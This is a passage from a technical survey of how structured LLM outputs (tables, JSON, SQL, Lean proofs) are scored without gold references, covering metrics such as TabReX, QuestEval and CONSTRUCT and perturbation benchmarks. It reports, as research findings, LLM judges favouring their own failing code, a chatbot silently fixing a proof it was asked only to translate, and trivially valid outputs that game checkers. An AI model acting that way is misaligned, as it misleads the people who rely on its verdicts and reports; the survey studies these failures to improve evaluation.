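|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds, staff | 120 | 45 | 75 |
| York, staff | 45 | 120 | 75 |

No row or column is missing or extra, so the table penalty is 0. If each deviation is the difference divided by the larger number, it is 75/120 = 0.625. Then:

Γ = 0.9 × (0.625 + 0.625) = 1.125  
cell penalty = 0.8 × 0.8 × 1.125 / 2 = 0.36

B's penalty is 0.36, and A's is 0 because row order has no effect. TabReX judges both tables correctly without a gold record, but its weights are debatable. A table that left out York would be penalized 0.45 for the missing row alone, which is more than B's penalty for two wrong staff numbers. The penalty also depends on the size of the table. If B made the same swap in a list of 300 offices, its penalty would fall to about 0.002, and a user who looked only at the score would probably miss the error. The alignment would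 still show which two cells were wrong.

TabReX can't detect candidate C's mistake, because a table cell has no quotation marks to distinguish text from a number. It also doesn't use the instruction, so if a user asks for two facts from a long report, the other facts count as missing. Values that the model has to work out are another problem. If only Acme's total and the York figure are given, the right answer for Leeds, 120, doesn't appear in the text. The extraction prompt forbids invented data, so TabReX would probably count 120 as extra.

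The score also depends on the model that extracts the facts. Anvekar and colleagues had people write 364 triples for 30 short texts and compared them with the triples from three models. Few matched word for word, but F1 was between 0.84 and 0.91 when paraphrases counted as matches. They then scored the same 30 tables with each set of triples. The average score barely changed, and they conclude that the choice of extractor matters little. But the rank correlation with the scores from human triples was only 0.71 to 0.83, so the ranking of individual tables did change. The choice of extractor therefore matters more for deciding whether to accept one table than for comparing models over many tables.

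The evaluator needs one model call per text to extract the triples, which can be reused for every table made from that text, and one call per table to align them. Anvekar and colleagues used GPT-5-nano, a small, cheap model.

### Asking the same questions of both

Another way to compare an output with its source is to write questions from one and try to answer them from the other. Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021) designed this method, *QuestEval*, for summaries. One model picks out names and nouns from one text and writes a question for each, with that name or noun as the answer. A second model then tries to answer the questions from the other text.

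Questions from the output measure precision. For each one, the evaluator compares the answer from the source with the answer from the output and scores how many words they share. Questions from the source measure recall, but the evaluator only checks whether the output contains an answer, not whether the answer is right. Scialom and colleagues chose this because comparing words would give no credit for "ACL" when the source has "Association for Computational Linguistics". The final score is the F1 of precision and recall.

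Candidate B shows the effect of this choice. Suppose there is one question for each of the six values and the models make no mistakes. "How many people work in Leeds?" has an answer in B, so it earns full credit for recall even though the answer is 45. All the other questions from the source have answers too, so recall is 1. In the other direction, only the questions about the name and the year get the same answer from both texts, so precision is 2/6. The final score is:

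2 × 0.33 × 1 / (0.33 + 1) = 0.5

QuestEval therefore notices the swap, but B still gets half marks.

Recall can also give more weight to important questions. To identify these, Scialom and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a human-written summary would answer a given question. Scoring a summary therefore requires no reference for that summary, but the weighting model is trained on reference summaries of other texts.

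Rebuffel, Scialom and colleagues (2021) adapted the method in *Data-QuestEval* to compare tables with text, although they grade text written from a table and not the reverse. No suitable questions about tables existed, so they took tables that already had descriptions, generated questions from the descriptions and trained their models to answer them from the tables. They also compare answers by meaning, so "Place of birth: France" can match "She is a French". In one of their examples, the data lists peritonitis as James Craig Watson's cause of death, while a garbled output has "james patson" dying in California. The question "Where did james patson die?" has no answer in the data and scores 0, so the reader can see what went wrong.

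The method's weak point is its reliance on models to generate and answer questions. Ito and colleagues note that it needs both good questions and a good system for answering them. An error in a field goes unnoticed if no question covers that field. When Rebuffel and colleagues used models trained on restaurant descriptions, the metric still worked on short sets of facts but gave inconclusive results on the larger tables of Wikipedia biographies. In the original method, the number of questions and answers grows with the length of the text. Anvekar and colleagues reduced this to two calls per table by using a general language model, but report that the metric often penalises harmless changes in order or layout.

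### When the input contains the answer

In a conversion task, such as turning a JSON record into XML, the input already has all the right values in the right places. *Structure-BiEval* uses this to test models without human annotation. It uses a fixed template to describe a structured record in plain sentences, such as `Under the path root/users/name, there exists a node with value "Alice"`. For tables, the sentences give the row and column of each value. The model has to rebuild the record in a given format from this description. A parser then turns the result into a tree and compares it with the original.

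Strictly speaking, the original record is a gold reference, but nobody has to write it. The evaluator can make as many tests as it has records, and the benchmark has 3,800. Scoring needs only a parser and the tree edit distance from the previous section, plus a second measure for content:

content accuracy = values that both records have at the same path / all distinct path-value pairs in either record

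Candidate B shares four values with the original, and each record has two that the other lacks, so B scores 4/8 = 0.5. The evaluator scores an output that doesn't parse as 0, without trying to repair it.

Ito and colleagues describe a similar test for machine translation, in which a second model translates the output back and the evaluator compares the result with the input. A bad back-translation can make a good translation look wrong. *Structure-BiEval* avoids most of this problem because its templates and parsers follow fixed rules.

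The test misses candidate C's error because the prompt tells the model to store every value as text. It also penalises tables with rows in a different order, which is reasonable if the description numbers the rows but unfair to a user who doesn't care about their order. The bigger limitation is that every value comes with its exact location, so the model never has to find or work out anything. The test therefore measures how well a model handles structural difficulty, but barely measures how well it handles content difficulty. It still isn't easy, as Llama-3.1-70B had a content accuracy of 0.93 on simple records but only 0.69 on nested ones.

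Jiang and colleagues also include conversion tasks in StructEval. For these tasks, a language model reads the input and lists the field names and nesting that the output must keep. An output that preserved the structure but changed a value would still pass these checks.

### An LLM judge with a rubric

An LLM judge can apply criteria that are hard to write as code, and it can use the instruction, schema and source together. Its rubric doesn't have to contain any answers. For the Acme record, one item might be "Each office has the staff number that the text gives for that city". This item would work just as well for any other company, but the judge has to find the numbers itself.

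*AJ-Bench* (2026) includes a detailed prompt for checking search results in a table. The judge receives one row at a time, checks every field, records each claim as supported, contradicted or not verifiable, and then passes or fails the row. Checking rows individually makes a wrong cell harder to overlook, but the judge can't detect missing rows. The prompt also tells it not to consider whether the row answers the whole query.

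Goh and Mueller compare several ways to divide up the work. Their judge receives the original prompt, which includes the document, along with the schema and the output:

| Set-up | Calls for 50 fields | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One score for the whole record | 1 | Overlooks mistakes in some fields |
| A list of scores, one per field | 1 | Finds fewer wrong fields than separate calls |
| A separate call for each field | 50 | Slow and expensive |

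One company told them that separate calls had exceeded its usage limits on financial documents with more than 50 fields. Their own method, CONSTRUCT, always makes five calls in parallel. Some ask the judge to score the whole record, some ask it to score each field, and some ask it to list doubtful fields before scoring the record. Listed fields get 0.1 and the others get 0.9. The method then averages the scores across the calls.

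CONSTRUCT combines field scores into a record score using the harmonic mean, since one wrong field makes the whole record wrong. On the invoice with the impossible date, the four fields scored 0.99, 0.03, 0.16 and 0.98. Their harmonic mean is 0.10, while their ordinary average is 0.54, which might look acceptable. In the paper's tests, CONSTRUCT found wrong fields more reliably than separate calls did, although the judge was GPT-4.1-mini, a fairly small model.

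CONSTRUCT scores only the top-level fields of a record. For candidate B, it could flag `offices`, but a person would still have to find the wrong numbers, which would take a while in a list of 300. CONSTRUCT also doesn't determine which records to accept. A firm can send the lowest-scoring records to a person, but it has to decide how many it can check.

The judge may also misread a document in the same way as the model that wrote the output, especially if they are the same model. Even five calls could then all return the same wrong answer.

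## What theory says each kind of score can establish

Let A(x) be the set of all acceptable outputs for a task x. For the Acme instruction, this set contains both the gold record and candidate A, because the offices can come in either order. If Acme had ten offices, they could be listed in more than 3.6 million acceptable orders. A score is error-free only if it accepts every member of A(x) and nothing else.

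One gold reference, g, is a single member of A(x). If the evaluator accepts only an exact copy of g, there are no false acceptances (as long as g is right), but every other member of A(x) becomes a false rejection. Schema validity has the opposite weakness. If the schema demands only what the task requires, every right output passes, but so do many wrong ones. With C(x) as the set of outputs that pass:

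{g} ⊆ A(x) ⊆ C(x)

The sign ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. An output equal to g is right, and an output outside C(x) is wrong, but these two tests can't determine whether any other output is right. Candidates A and B both pass the schema and differ from the gold text, so the tests can't distinguish them, even though only A is right.

Matching methods widen {g} by treating more outputs as equal to the gold one. For example, pairing the offices by city adds candidate A. A comparison that ignored where each value appears would go too far and also accept candidate B. Some tasks have several right answers that no sensible rule would treat as equal. If the instruction asks for one city where Acme has staff, both Leeds and York are right, so the evaluator needs two gold answers or a check against the source. Ito and colleagues note that many text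 tasks need several references for similar reasons. Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026) point out in *Reasoning without Gold Standards* that writing even one reference in mathematics and formal logic may require solving the task.

Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, replace the set with a probability distribution. They study the translation of mathematical statements from ordinary language into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. For each sentence, the distribution covers all the formal versions that competent mathematicians would accept, weighted by how likely each is. A candidate is ε-faithful if, with probability at least 1 − ε, it is provably equivalent to a version drawn from this distribution. If half the experts would read a sentence one way and half another, and the two readings aren't equivalent, no candidate can agree with more than half of them. This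 disagreement comes from ambiguity in the sentence, which a single gold reference would hide.

### When passing a check is enough

A check can replace a gold reference completely if C(x) = A(x), meaning that its conditions fully define a right answer. This is true of some purely formal instructions. If a user wants a JSON list of five strings, each eight characters long, a short program can test everything the user asked for. If the strings must also be names of English towns, the same program tests only part of the task.

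A formal planning task has a starting state, a goal and a list of actions, each with conditions that must hold beforehand and changes that it makes. A plan validator takes the steps in order, checks each action's conditions, applies its changes, and finally checks whether the goal holds. Suppose a van in Leeds has to fetch a parcel from York. The plan "drive to York, load, drive to Leeds, unload" passes. A plan that starts with "load" fails because the van and the parcel are in different cities. A plan that goes through Hull also passes because it reaches the goal. Requiring plans to match a gold plan as well would only add false rejections, such as rejecting the route through Hull when the gold plan is direct.

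The validator isn't enough if the user asks for the shortest plan, because checking that a plan is valid doesn't rule out a shorter one. It also relies on the description of the actions. If that description leaves out fuel, a plan can pass even though the van would run out partway.

A formal proof of a fixed statement is the other standard case. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) calls a proof checker an oracle verifier because it never accepts a wrong proof. The checker may run out of time on a correct one, but the model can then try again. The paper classes unit tests and LLM judges as imperfect verifiers, along with a travel-planning system in which AI critics check the constraints. Although this is also a planning task, an AI critic can misjudge a constraint that a validator would compute.

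Carro and colleagues argue that a human or AI evaluator is needed only if the criteria aren't mathematically defined and nobody has annotated the data in advance. All three tasks meet this condition.

### A correct proof of something else

A check that suffices for one task may not suffice for another, even when the output is the same. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, with a faulty proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked for the argument in Lean, the chatbot returned a correct proof with the factors repaired. Lean accepts this output, which is right if the task was to prove the claim but wrong if it was to translate the argument so that Lean could test it.

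Bastounis and colleagues found the same thing on a much larger scale in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. The Lean code proves the theorem. But one lemma in the written paper controls a function with four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean result needs five and is therefore weaker. They conclude that the Lean proof doesn't establish the written lemma, not that the lemma is false.

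Translating the statement itself is riskier, because then even the theorem can change. In one of their examples, a text defines n as the smallest natural number for which x₁ + x₂ = n has no solution, sets r = 1/(n + 1), and claims that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The equation always has a solution, so n and r don't exist. But a natural Lean translation uses a function that returns the smallest member of a set, or 0 if the set is empty. This makes n equal to 0 and r equal to 1, so Lean accepts the claim even though r is undefined in the original text. A similar error can occur in data extraction. If a schema requires an integer for `staff` and the document doesn't give one, a model can write 0, and the record will be valid.

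On DriftBench, Mohammad and Sheikh's set of 2,183 pairs of sentences and Lean statements, type-checking caught only 41.2 percent of the statements whose meaning had changed. Their method caught 89.6 percent and wrongly flagged 3.0 percent of the faithful ones. It uses a language model to generate probes, which are statements that should or shouldn't follow from the original sentence, and uses Lean to test whether they follow from the translation. If each probe independently has a chance α of exposing a given error, the chance that k probes all miss it is (1 − α)ᵏ. For the kind of error that was hardest to expose, α was about 0.31, so 13 probes would bring the chance of a miss below 1 percent. But α is zero for some differences in convention, so adding probes can't expose them. Similarly, adding SQL test databases doesn't help if none contains the case that exposes the error.

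A gold statement helps, but comparing a translation with it can still go wrong. *ProofBridge* (2025) tests whether a translated theorem means the same as the gold one by proving in Lean that each implies the other. Taken literally, this test accepts too much, because in ordinary logic any two provable statements imply each other. It would count "there are infinitely many odd numbers" and "there are infinitely many primes" as equivalent. In practice, the prover has limited time and methods and usually can't prove a hard theorem from scratch, so the test works better than its literal definition would.

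Bastounis and colleagues also show that no program can decide in every case whether a definition like that of n refers to anything, even if it could solve the halting problem (deciding whether a given program ever stops). Hence no program can translate all mathematics faithfully and always refuse when it should. This worst-case result relies on equations chosen to be hard. It rules out a perfect check but does not limit how well a check can do on ordinary textbook statements or invoices.

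### What a pass is worth as tasks get harder

Most checks on structured outputs are necessary conditions and no more, so the practical question is how much a pass should raise one's confidence. Let c be the share of outputs that are right before any check. Suppose the check passes every right output and a share p of the wrong ones. Then:

P(right | pass) = c / (c + (1 − c)p)

Take 1,000 outputs on an easy task, with c = 0.95 and p = 0.2. All 950 right ones pass, along with 10 of the 50 wrong ones, so 950 of 960 passes are right, or 0.99. On a hard task, c might be 0.4 and p 0.95. Then 400 right outputs pass along with 570 wrong ones, and only 0.41 of the passes are right. Changing one number at a time shows how much each contributes:

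| Share right before the check | Passes 20% of wrong outputs | Passes 95% of wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.41 |

In the right-hand column, the check has almost no effect. A team that found 95 percent of passed records to be right on its easy documents might attribute this to the validator, when it was due to the model's accuracy on those documents. With the same validator, a smaller share of passed records would be right on harder documents.

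Strict comparison with one gold reference goes wrong at the other end. Suppose it rejects every wrong output and also half of the right ones, because they differ harmlessly from the gold text. On the easy task, it rejects 475 right outputs and 50 wrong ones, so 90 percent of its rejections are false. On the hard task, it rejects 200 right and 600 wrong, and 25 percent are false. Passes from a loose check therefore deserve the most suspicion on hard tasks, and rejections by a strict comparison deserve the most on easy ones. (A hard task may also have more right answers that differ from the gold one, which would push the 25 percent up.)

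Whether a given probability is good enough depends on how much harm mistakes do. If a right output brings a benefit of 1 and a wrong one does harm of k, accepting every pass does more good than harm on average only if k is less than the ratio of right to wrong passes, which is 95 on the easy task and 0.7 on the hard one. A firm whose wrong payments cost more than its right ones save should not rely on the check for the hard task.

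For any one task, the first output to pass a check is as likely to be right as any other that passes, so retrying until one passes doesn't make that output more reliable. Stroebl and colleagues tested this on programming tasks, using a benchmark's ordinary unit tests as the check and a much larger set of tests to judge whether programs were correct. Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the first set and failed the second. When wrong programs carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, and for some weak models it was zero.

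Adding a check to such a loop can increase the share of tasks for which it returns a wrong output that passed every check. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on this pass-but-wrong rate, w. If a loop returns right outputs on 60 percent of tasks and wrong ones on 20 percent, and a new check rejects 5 percent of those right outputs and misses 40 percent of the wrong ones, the new w is between 0.4 × 20 = 8 percent and 20 + 0.05 × 60 = 23 percent. The rate can rise because the model tries again after a right output is rejected, and its next attempt may be wrong and pass. A check with no false rejections can't raise w. The bound assumes that the new check doesn't change the sequence of attempts, which isn't quite true when the model is given feedback.

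For checks of form, p should rise with content difficulty, because most mistakes on such tasks are wrong values, and a wrong staff number is as valid in form as a right one. p may fall with structural difficulty, because more of the mistakes are broken lists and missing fields, which a validator catches. For final answers in mathematics, *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that solutions that pass automatic marking but fail a manual check become more common on harder benchmarks.

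In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 LLMs judge each other's answers to 4,444 problems without seeing the gold answers. On harder problems, the judges rejected more correct answers, but the number of wrong answers they accepted didn't change consistently. The judges tended to solve each problem themselves and use their own solution in place of a gold reference, and on hard problems that solution was often wrong.

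Testing a stronger model raised p, the share of wrong answers that the judge passes. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68 percent of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17 percent of those from Qwen3-32B, so p rose from 0.32 to 0.83. Strong models contradict themselves less, and their mistakes stay consistent throughout a solution. When the model is stronger, an answer that passes is more likely to be right, but the check is less useful. For example, if half of the weaker model's answers and four-fifths of the stronger model's were right, and the judge passed every right answer, keeping only the answers that passed would raise the share of right answers from 0.50 to 0.76 for the weaker model and from 0.80 to only 0.83 for the stronger one.

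### A metric that is also a generator

*On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) makes the best-known argument against reference-free scores, focusing on translation and summaries. A reference-free metric uses only an input x and an output y to compute a score M(x, y). A model that generates text also scores possible outputs for an input and looks for one with a high score. The metric can therefore serve as a generator by returning the y with the highest M(x, y). A reference-based metric can't be used this way because it needs the gold answer, which a model doesn't have when it generates text.

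They conclude that anyone can optimise the metric at test time without building a better model. They also conclude that the metric will favour outputs like those it would generate and mark down outputs that are better than its own, including those written by people.

To test the first, they had an existing translation system produce several translations of each sentence and kept the one that scored highest on COMET-QE, a metric trained to predict human ratings. From German to English, the chosen translations scored 0.478 on COMET-QE, compared with 0.347 for the best system in the 2019 competition. Metrics that used references rated optimised outputs like these average or below in many cases. Another metric, Prism-src, scores a translation by the probability a translation model assigns it. The German word *Kater* means both "tomcat" and "hangover", and Prism-src scored a sentence in which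 a man "has only one powerful cat" higher than the human translation about a hangover.

For the second consequence, Deutsch and colleagues treated each metric's highest-scoring output as a gold reference and compared other systems' outputs with it. The resulting scores correlated with the metric's own scores at 0.95 for Prism-src, 0.92 for COMET-QE and 0.88 for QuestEval, the question-answering metric. A reference-free metric of this kind behaves much like a reference-based one whose gold answers come from a model. They advise researchers to use these metrics for diagnosis, such as finding translations that need editing, and to collect human references for measuring progress. They accept that some qualities, such as a summary's faithfulness to its source, can be assessed without a reference.

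The argument is disputed. An earlier study by Agrawal and others found that a translation model could correctly rank systems that were better than it. Deutsch and colleagues reply that the bias exists even if that study found no harm to the rankings, and Ito and colleagues consider the question open. In the 2022 evidence, nobody rated the optimised translations by hand, so the claim that they were poor rests on reference-based metrics.

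Those metrics have a similar problem. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, generated 20 translations of each sentence and picked the one that scored highest on a reference-based metric, using the other candidates as references. Choosing with COMET-22 raised the COMET-22 score from 87.2 to 88.4 for English to Chinese, while chrF, which counts shared strings of characters, fell from 43.2 to 39.8. Choosing with an LLM judge for Chinese to English raised the judge's score but lowered both chrF and COMET. Selection also inflated scores on related metrics, so using one of those for the final evaluation doesn't fully solve the problem. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) more carefully selects with one reference-free metric and evaluates with several reference-based metrics and human ratings.

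The 2022 argument is therefore too broad. Optimising against any score, with or without a reference, can make the score less reliable. Reference-free scores differ only in how easily and exactly one can optimise against them.

### Judges and their own mistakes

LLM judges now do much of the scoring that those metrics used to do, and they are themselves generators. It is hard to prove that they favour their own text because, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) notes, a judge may rate its own text higher simply because the text is better.

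Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoid this problem by using requirements that a program can check. They take only the requirements that an output fails and measure how often the judge marks them as met. They then divide the rate for the judge's own outputs by the rate for unrelated models' outputs. A ratio of 1 means no favouritism.

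On LiveCodeBench, where the judge decides whether code passes a given test, the ratio was significantly above 1 for eight of twelve judges. It was about 1.8 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 6 for GPT-oss-120B and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, right on 97 percent of the tests, but its few mistakes were disproportionately about its own code. Favouritism may not be the whole reason, because a model may repeat its own misreading of the task when it judges, but either cause is equally bad for someone who relies on the verdict.

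The bias was much weaker on IFEval, whose prompts include simple requirements such as "no commas". Eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two significantly so. IFEval is the benchmark closest to an instruction check on a structured output, and its results suggest that simple requirements allow less self-preference. A program can test these requirements, so they don't need a judge.

A majority vote among five judges from different families reduced the bias but didn't remove it. Choosing a judge from another family, as Carro and colleagues recommend, may not be enough either. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like them, even unrelated ones, which is roughly what we would expect from the 2022 argument.

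Judges without a reference can also score all responses too generously. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), a Llama 70B judge rated single responses from 1 to 5. In pairs where GPT-4 had preferred one response, the judge gave that response a higher score 50.1 percent of the time and an equal or higher score 92.6 percent of the time. More than 40 percent of the pairs were therefore ties, and any threshold on the score would pass or fail both responses in a tied pair.

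### Checks with no model behind them

A schema validator doesn't use a model and gives every valid record the same result, so it can't favour outputs from a similar model or penalise human work for being unusual. Two of the three consequences that Deutsch and colleagues draw therefore don't apply to it.

The remaining one applies with full force, because a validator is even easier to optimise than a translation metric. This record passes the Acme schema:

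```json
{"name": "", "founded": 0, "offices": []}
```

If a schema has no required fields, a program could return an empty record for every company without opening a document and score 100 percent for schema validity. Stricter rules don't help much. If the schema requires a name and at least one office, the program can return a company called "X" with one employee in a city called "X". Similarly, `SELECT 1` passes a check that an SQL query runs without an error, whatever the query was supposed to find. Lean has a keyword, `sorry`, that stands in for a missing proof, which is why serious tests forbid it.

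One way to test whether a check gives evidence about content is to write an output before seeing the source or the question. If that output passes, the check by itself gives no such evidence. The plan validator does well on this test, because a plan written in advance passes only if it happens to solve the task.

Optimisation also changes p. Many systems now use constrained decoding, which stops the model at every step from writing anything that would break the schema. Every finished output then passes, right or wrong, so p = 1 and the formula gives P(right | pass) = c. The validity score is perfect, but a pass is no evidence that the values are right. Constrained decoding is still useful because a program can read every record. Benchmarks that measure both form and content find large gaps between the two.

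Source-grounded checks are harder to satisfy with empty content if they count missing facts as well as invented ones. TabReX would penalise an empty Acme table for omitting both offices. But if TabReX's extraction model misreads the source, an output that repeats the error will score better than one that corrects it.

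## Experiments that damage correct structures on purpose

The calculations in the last section used made-up values for p, the share of wrong outputs that a check passes. One way to measure such values is to deliberately change a structure known to be correct; each change is called a perturbation. Because the researchers know what they changed, they know whether the result is still correct and, if not, roughly how wrong it is. They can then test whether a score reflects this.

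Candidates A and B are both perturbations of the gold Acme record. A reorders the offices, which is harmless, and B swaps two staff numbers, which is harmful. A good score gives A full marks and B fewer. An experiment needs both kinds of change. With only harmful changes, a character-by-character comparison would look perfect because it rejects every change. A rule that accepts everything would look just as good if all the changes were harmless.

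Harmless changes also show how much a score moves when it should not. *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026), which deals with ordinary prose, compares each harmful change with the most heavily rewritten harmless version of the same samples. A metric counts as detecting a contradiction only if it penalises the contradiction more than the rewording.

### Planting errors in queries

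The simplest experiments plant one error in a correct query. *SQLMorph* (Malekpour, Riahi and colleagues, 2026) did this with gold queries from BIRD, a benchmark of questions to turn into SQL. It used 15 kinds of change, such as dropping a column or removing a filter. Execution accuracy, which measures only whether two queries return the same result, fell to zero for all 15, so it could not separate slight errors from serious ones.

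They therefore also measured precision and recall over the cells of the result. Both are 100 for the gold query, and the table shows how many points they lost when columns had to match by name:

| Change to the gold query | Precision lost | Recall lost |
|---|---|---|
| Drop one requested column | 0 | 43 |
| Remove the condition on groups of rows | 61 | 0 |
| Remove the whole row filter | 96 | 54 |
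| Add all the other columns | 93 | 10 |
| Swap a sum for an average, or similar | 100 | 100 |

The two numbers distinguish a query that returns too little from one that returns too much, but they are less convincing as a measure of severity. Adding every column usually leaves the requested data in the result, yet it lowered F1 by 87 points, while shifting the boundary of a filter lowered it by only 63 to 73. Malekpour and colleagues had expected the extra columns not to lower the score in this setting, which is supposed to ignore them. The experiment also includes no harmless rewrites of the queries, so it can't measure false rejections.

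Planted errors can also show how well a benchmark's test inputs catch mistakes. *DatalogBench* (2026) covers Datalog, a query language made of logical rules, and judges a program by running it on several inputs. It made every possible change of three kinds to 136 reference programs, which produced 1,521 altered programs that still compiled. The first test input distinguished 1,246 of them (81.9 percent) from the originals, and the remaining inputs raised this to 1,440 (94.7 percent). The other 81 are either equivalent to the originals or fail only on inputs that the benchmark lacks. For this mix of errors, p, the share of wrong programs that pass, is therefore at most 5.3 percent.

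### Twelve changes to each table

TabReX-Bench, the benchmark that Anvekar and colleagues built to test their table metric, has both harmless and harmful changes. It starts from 710 tables in six datasets, including financial reports, hospital records and basketball results. Each table has twelve altered versions, which makes 8,520. (The published total of 9,120 seems to include the originals from four of the datasets.)

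Six of the twelve changes keep the data intact. They reorder rows, rephrase cells or convert units, for instance from 12 km to 7.456 miles. The other six alter the data by deleting a column, adding rows, swapping the contents of two columns or changing numbers. A language model wrote a program for each table that made all twelve versions at once. People checked a fifth of the data and agreed with each other on 91 percent of the changes.

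Both groups have easy, medium and hard versions, but "hard" means something different in each. A hard harmless version combines three or more changes, so it looks less like the original and a metric is more likely to reject it by mistake. For the harmful versions, the model was told to change numbers by 5 to 10 percent at the easy level and by 20 to 50 percent at the hard level, although larger errors should be easier to notice. The model also had to combine weak changes, such as misspellings, with strong ones, such as deleting rows. The benchmark therefore probably contains few tables with a single small mistake, the kind of error that a firm processing invoices may worry about most.

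The table below gives Spearman's rank correlation between each score's ranking of the twelve versions and the human ranking, and how often each score gave two versions the same result.

| Score | Compares the table with | Rank correlation | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Gold table | 0.46 | 58% |
| P-Score | Gold table | 0.49 | 7% |
| H-Score | Gold table | 0.57 | 1% |
| QuestEval | Source text | 0.63 | 3% |
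| TabReX | Source text | 0.75 | 14% |
| TabXEval | Gold table | 0.80 | 45% |

H-Score uses fixed rules to compare structure and content, and P-Score is a language model's rating from 0 to 10. *TabXEval* (Pancholi, Bafna and colleagues, 2025) matches the rows and columns of the two tables, then has a language model compare the cells. ROUGE-L came last at 0.31, and simple averages of several metrics also did worse than TabReX.

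The two scores that work without a gold table beat every score that uses one, except TabXEval. A gold table is therefore not enough, because the method of comparison matters more than the design of most of these metrics reflects. Anvekar and colleagues write that TabReX has the best agreement with people, but TabXEval ranks first in their own figures. They count TabXEval's many ties against it.

### What the ties reveal

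Some ties are correct, because the six harmless versions of a table contain the same facts and a metric that ignores presentation should give them all the same score. Twelve versions make 66 pairs, and an ideal metric would tie on at least the 15 pairs (23 percent) in which both versions are harmless. If people ranked every harmless version above every harmful one, and the metric ordered the harmful ones exactly as they did, its rank correlation with their ranking would be 0.94 rather than 1, because people had to put the harmless versions in some order too.

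TabReX gives tied scores to only 14 percent of pairs. This low rate is not a clear advantage, because it means TabReX must give different scores to some tables that differ only in presentation.

TabXEval's 45 percent tie rate suggests the opposite problem. A test that only sorted versions into "harmless" and "harmful", and was always right, would tie on 30 of the 66 pairs, or 45 percent, and its correlation with the human order would be 0.87. TabXEval has the same tie rate and a slightly lower correlation. It may reach these figures in another way, but they are what one would expect from a metric that detects damage well and grades its severity poorly. Such a metric would suit a firm that only has to accept or reject a table, but would be less useful to a researcher comparing two models that both make mistakes.

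### How stable the scores are on hard changes

Anvekar and colleagues also plotted each metric's sensitivity and specificity on easy and hard changes. Sensitivity usually means the share of harmful changes that a test catches, and specificity the share of harmless ones that it lets through. TabReX and TabXEval performed similarly on easy and hard changes and kept a good balance between sensitivity and specificity, although TabXEval moved slightly further from the ideal on hard changes. The embedding-based metrics lost considerable sensitivity or specificity, while exact match, H-Score and P-Score lost sensitivity sharply.

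This last result is odd for exact match, which should reject heavily altered tables more easily than lightly altered ones. It would make sense if sensitivity here meant recognising tables that are still correct. Pancholi and colleagues, from the same laboratory, do describe high sensitivity as "consistently identifying correct table content". If sensitivity has that meaning here, exact match fails on hard changes because of a
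 familiar weakness: it rejects tables with several harmless alterations.

### How much help the metrics had

People judged the altered tables against the gold table, so their rankings measure closeness to that table. This favours TabXEval, which uses the same gold table. TabReX and QuestEval are given only a text of four to seven sentences, which a language model wrote from the gold table, so the text isn't independent of the table. In a sample of 30 such texts, people found an average of 12 facts, whereas the tables in the six datasets average between 13 and 142 cells. Comparing a table with the text can't reveal an error in a cell that the text doesn't mention. TabReX probably still did well because most of the harmful changes affect whole columns or many rows.

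TabReX agrees with human rankings partly because both follow similar rules. The human rankers received instructions to penalise a missing column most, then an extra column, a missing row and an extra row, and to consider wrong values only after the structure. TabReX's default weights follow much the same order, and Anvekar and colleagues describe the instructions as "aligned with the metric's property-driven principles". Under these rules, candidate B's swapped staff numbers are a smaller fault than one unnecessary column, although they would matter more to someone who pays salaries from the table.

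A metric's correlation with human judgments also depends on the mix of changes. Pancholi and colleagues had earlier tested TabXEval on 50 tables with five changes each, drawn from 16 types of error. Its rank correlation with human judgments was 0.44 on that set and 0.80 on TabReX-Bench, while H-Score's was 0.14 and 0.57. One likely reason is that half of the versions in TabReX-Bench are harmless and half contain large errors, so a metric gets much of its correlation just by separating the two groups. The underlying model also affects the result. On the earlier set, TabXEval's correlation ranged from 0.30 with a Gemini model to 0.44 with GPT-4o.

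### Damage copied from a production system

The changes in TabReX-Bench come from a list of possible errors, while those in WorkflowPerturb, built by Kanda and colleagues, come from LLEXUS, a system that they had run at Microsoft for more than two years. Engineers who maintain cloud services follow troubleshooting guides, which the original paper on the system, *LLexus*, describes as long, uneven in quality and dependent on unwritten knowledge. LLEXUS turns such a guide into a workflow that a computer can run. Several language-model agents choose the tools, order the steps, fill in each step and check the result. An engineer then reviews the workflow, and the system runs the approved version whenever the same kind of incident occurs.

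The approved workflow becomes the gold reference for later versions. Nobody has to write a reference specially, since the review is necessary anyway. When the team runs the same guide again, replaces the language model or rewrites an agent's prompt, the new workflow often looks quite different, and someone must decide whether it still does the same job. Comparing it with the approved version can detect a lost step, but it would also penalise a new version for adding a step the engineer had forgotten.

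The team kept seeing three differences. Here is how each would look in a workflow for customer support:

| Kind of change | Approved workflow | New workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Missing step | Find the order, check the warranty, send a replacement | Find the order, send a replacement |
| Merged steps | Find the order, check the warranty, send a replacement | Find the order and check the warranty, send a replacement |
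| Reworded step | Find the order, check the warranty, send a replacement | Look up the purchase, check the warranty, send a replacement |

Merged steps are harder to classify than missing steps, which are harmful, or reworded steps, which are harmless. A person could follow the merged workflow without trouble, but each step in LLEXUS is supposed to call one tool, so Kanda and colleagues treat merging as damage.

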